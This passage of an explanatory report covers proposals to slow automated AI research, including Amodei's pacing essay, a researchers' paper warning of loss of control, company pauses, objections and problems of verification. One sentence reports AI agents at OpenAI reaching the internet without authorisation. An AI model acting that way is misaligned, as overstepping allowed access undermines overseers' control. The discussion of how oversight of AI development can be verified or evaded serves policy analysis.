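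Cotra's estimates suggest that a company would reach a threshold of doubled progress only after automating much of its research. She thinks doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much research labour if labour and experimental compute matter about equally. She raises this to roughly ten times to allow for ideas getting harder to find.

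### The calls for a slower pace

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already called on the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on the risks could keep up. Amodei expected progress to seem fast even with a slowdown. His three proposed steps were independent evaluators inside companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and cooperation with China on safety without giving up export controls. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed with it.

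On 28 September, more than 20 researchers published a paper through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They warned that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. AI could then outpace society's ability to adapt, people could lose control of it, and checks on power could weaken.

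They asked governments to learn more about automated research inside companies and to prepare ways of slowing or pausing it. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) lists their suggestions, which include mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and safety requirements for testing powerful systems. They don't claim that an explosion is certain, but they argue that governments should build these tools beforehand because there would be little time to do so once one had begun. This makes sense even if an explosion is unlikely, provided the tools are cheap to maintain and hard to misuse.

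Companies have since taken some steps of their own. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents reached the internet without authorisation. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. Diario TI reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

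Meanwhile, Anthropic released two new frontier models on 9 November, and Google released four between mid-October and 18 November. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI say they want to slow down rather than stop. Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this approach in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, induces other companies to race too.

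### The case against slowing down

Competition is the most practical objection. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei says the leading American companies are usually a few months apart and usually lead Chinese ones by no more than six to 12 months. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if Chinese companies didn't wait as well, and the company that took over the lead might be less careful. Amodei would pair the waits with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres, but these only help if they slow Chinese companies by at least as much as the waits slow American ones.

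Slower progress also delays the benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many people would die during even a short delay. Delaying only research on new models would do less of this harm, because doctors and scientists could still use the current ones.

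Some opponents of limits doubt that an explosion is near. The September paper mentions possible obstacles, including shortages of computing power, long training runs and diminishing returns. Hyperdimensional illustrates diminishing returns with a system that goes from 90 to 99 per cent reliability after a tenfold increase in computing power, but only to 99.9 per cent after the next tenfold increase. By one estimate, the feedback loop at AI companies has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If the sceptics are right, strict limits would delay useful work to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. This is a stronger argument against a low cap on chips or a long pause than against a wait between steps, which does little harm when feedback is weak.

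Other critics distrust the people who would enforce the limits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks such rules would let the largest companies use their many lawyers to shape the law and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei's proposal partly answers this objection by exempting smaller companies, but they would face the rules as soon as they caught up. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, ETV Bharat reports. Self-policing avoids creating a regulator that is too powerful, but it leaves each company to decide how cautious to be.

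### How would anyone check?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its delay had happened. Outsiders didn't see the original start date or the plan behind it, and they won't see the new run begin. Some indirect evidence comes from Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, where the company said it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the critic believes that Anthropic did reschedule something, but notes that only the company can say when it is ready to resume.

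The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Researchers can use the new model for safety work immediately, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. A better method for finding errors in training data, for example, could make a model both more honest and more capable. An old model could also continue capabilities research using ideas or data the new one produced during work classed as safety work.

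A regulator can count large shipments of chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but neither shows what the chips are computing. The same hardware can serve customers in the morning and test training methods in the afternoon, and a discovery that doubles efficiency may be a few lines of code. A company could therefore comply with a cap on chips while breaking a limit on software research, without any change visible from outside.

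Embedded evaluators are the most promising answer because they could read the records that show which model worked on which project and when. Amodei proposes giving them access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors have. METR's work at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve, but Anthropic invited METR and could redact its report. An evaluator enforcing a legal limit would need access that the company couldn't withdraw, and a way to report a violation to a regulator even if the evidence had to stay secret.
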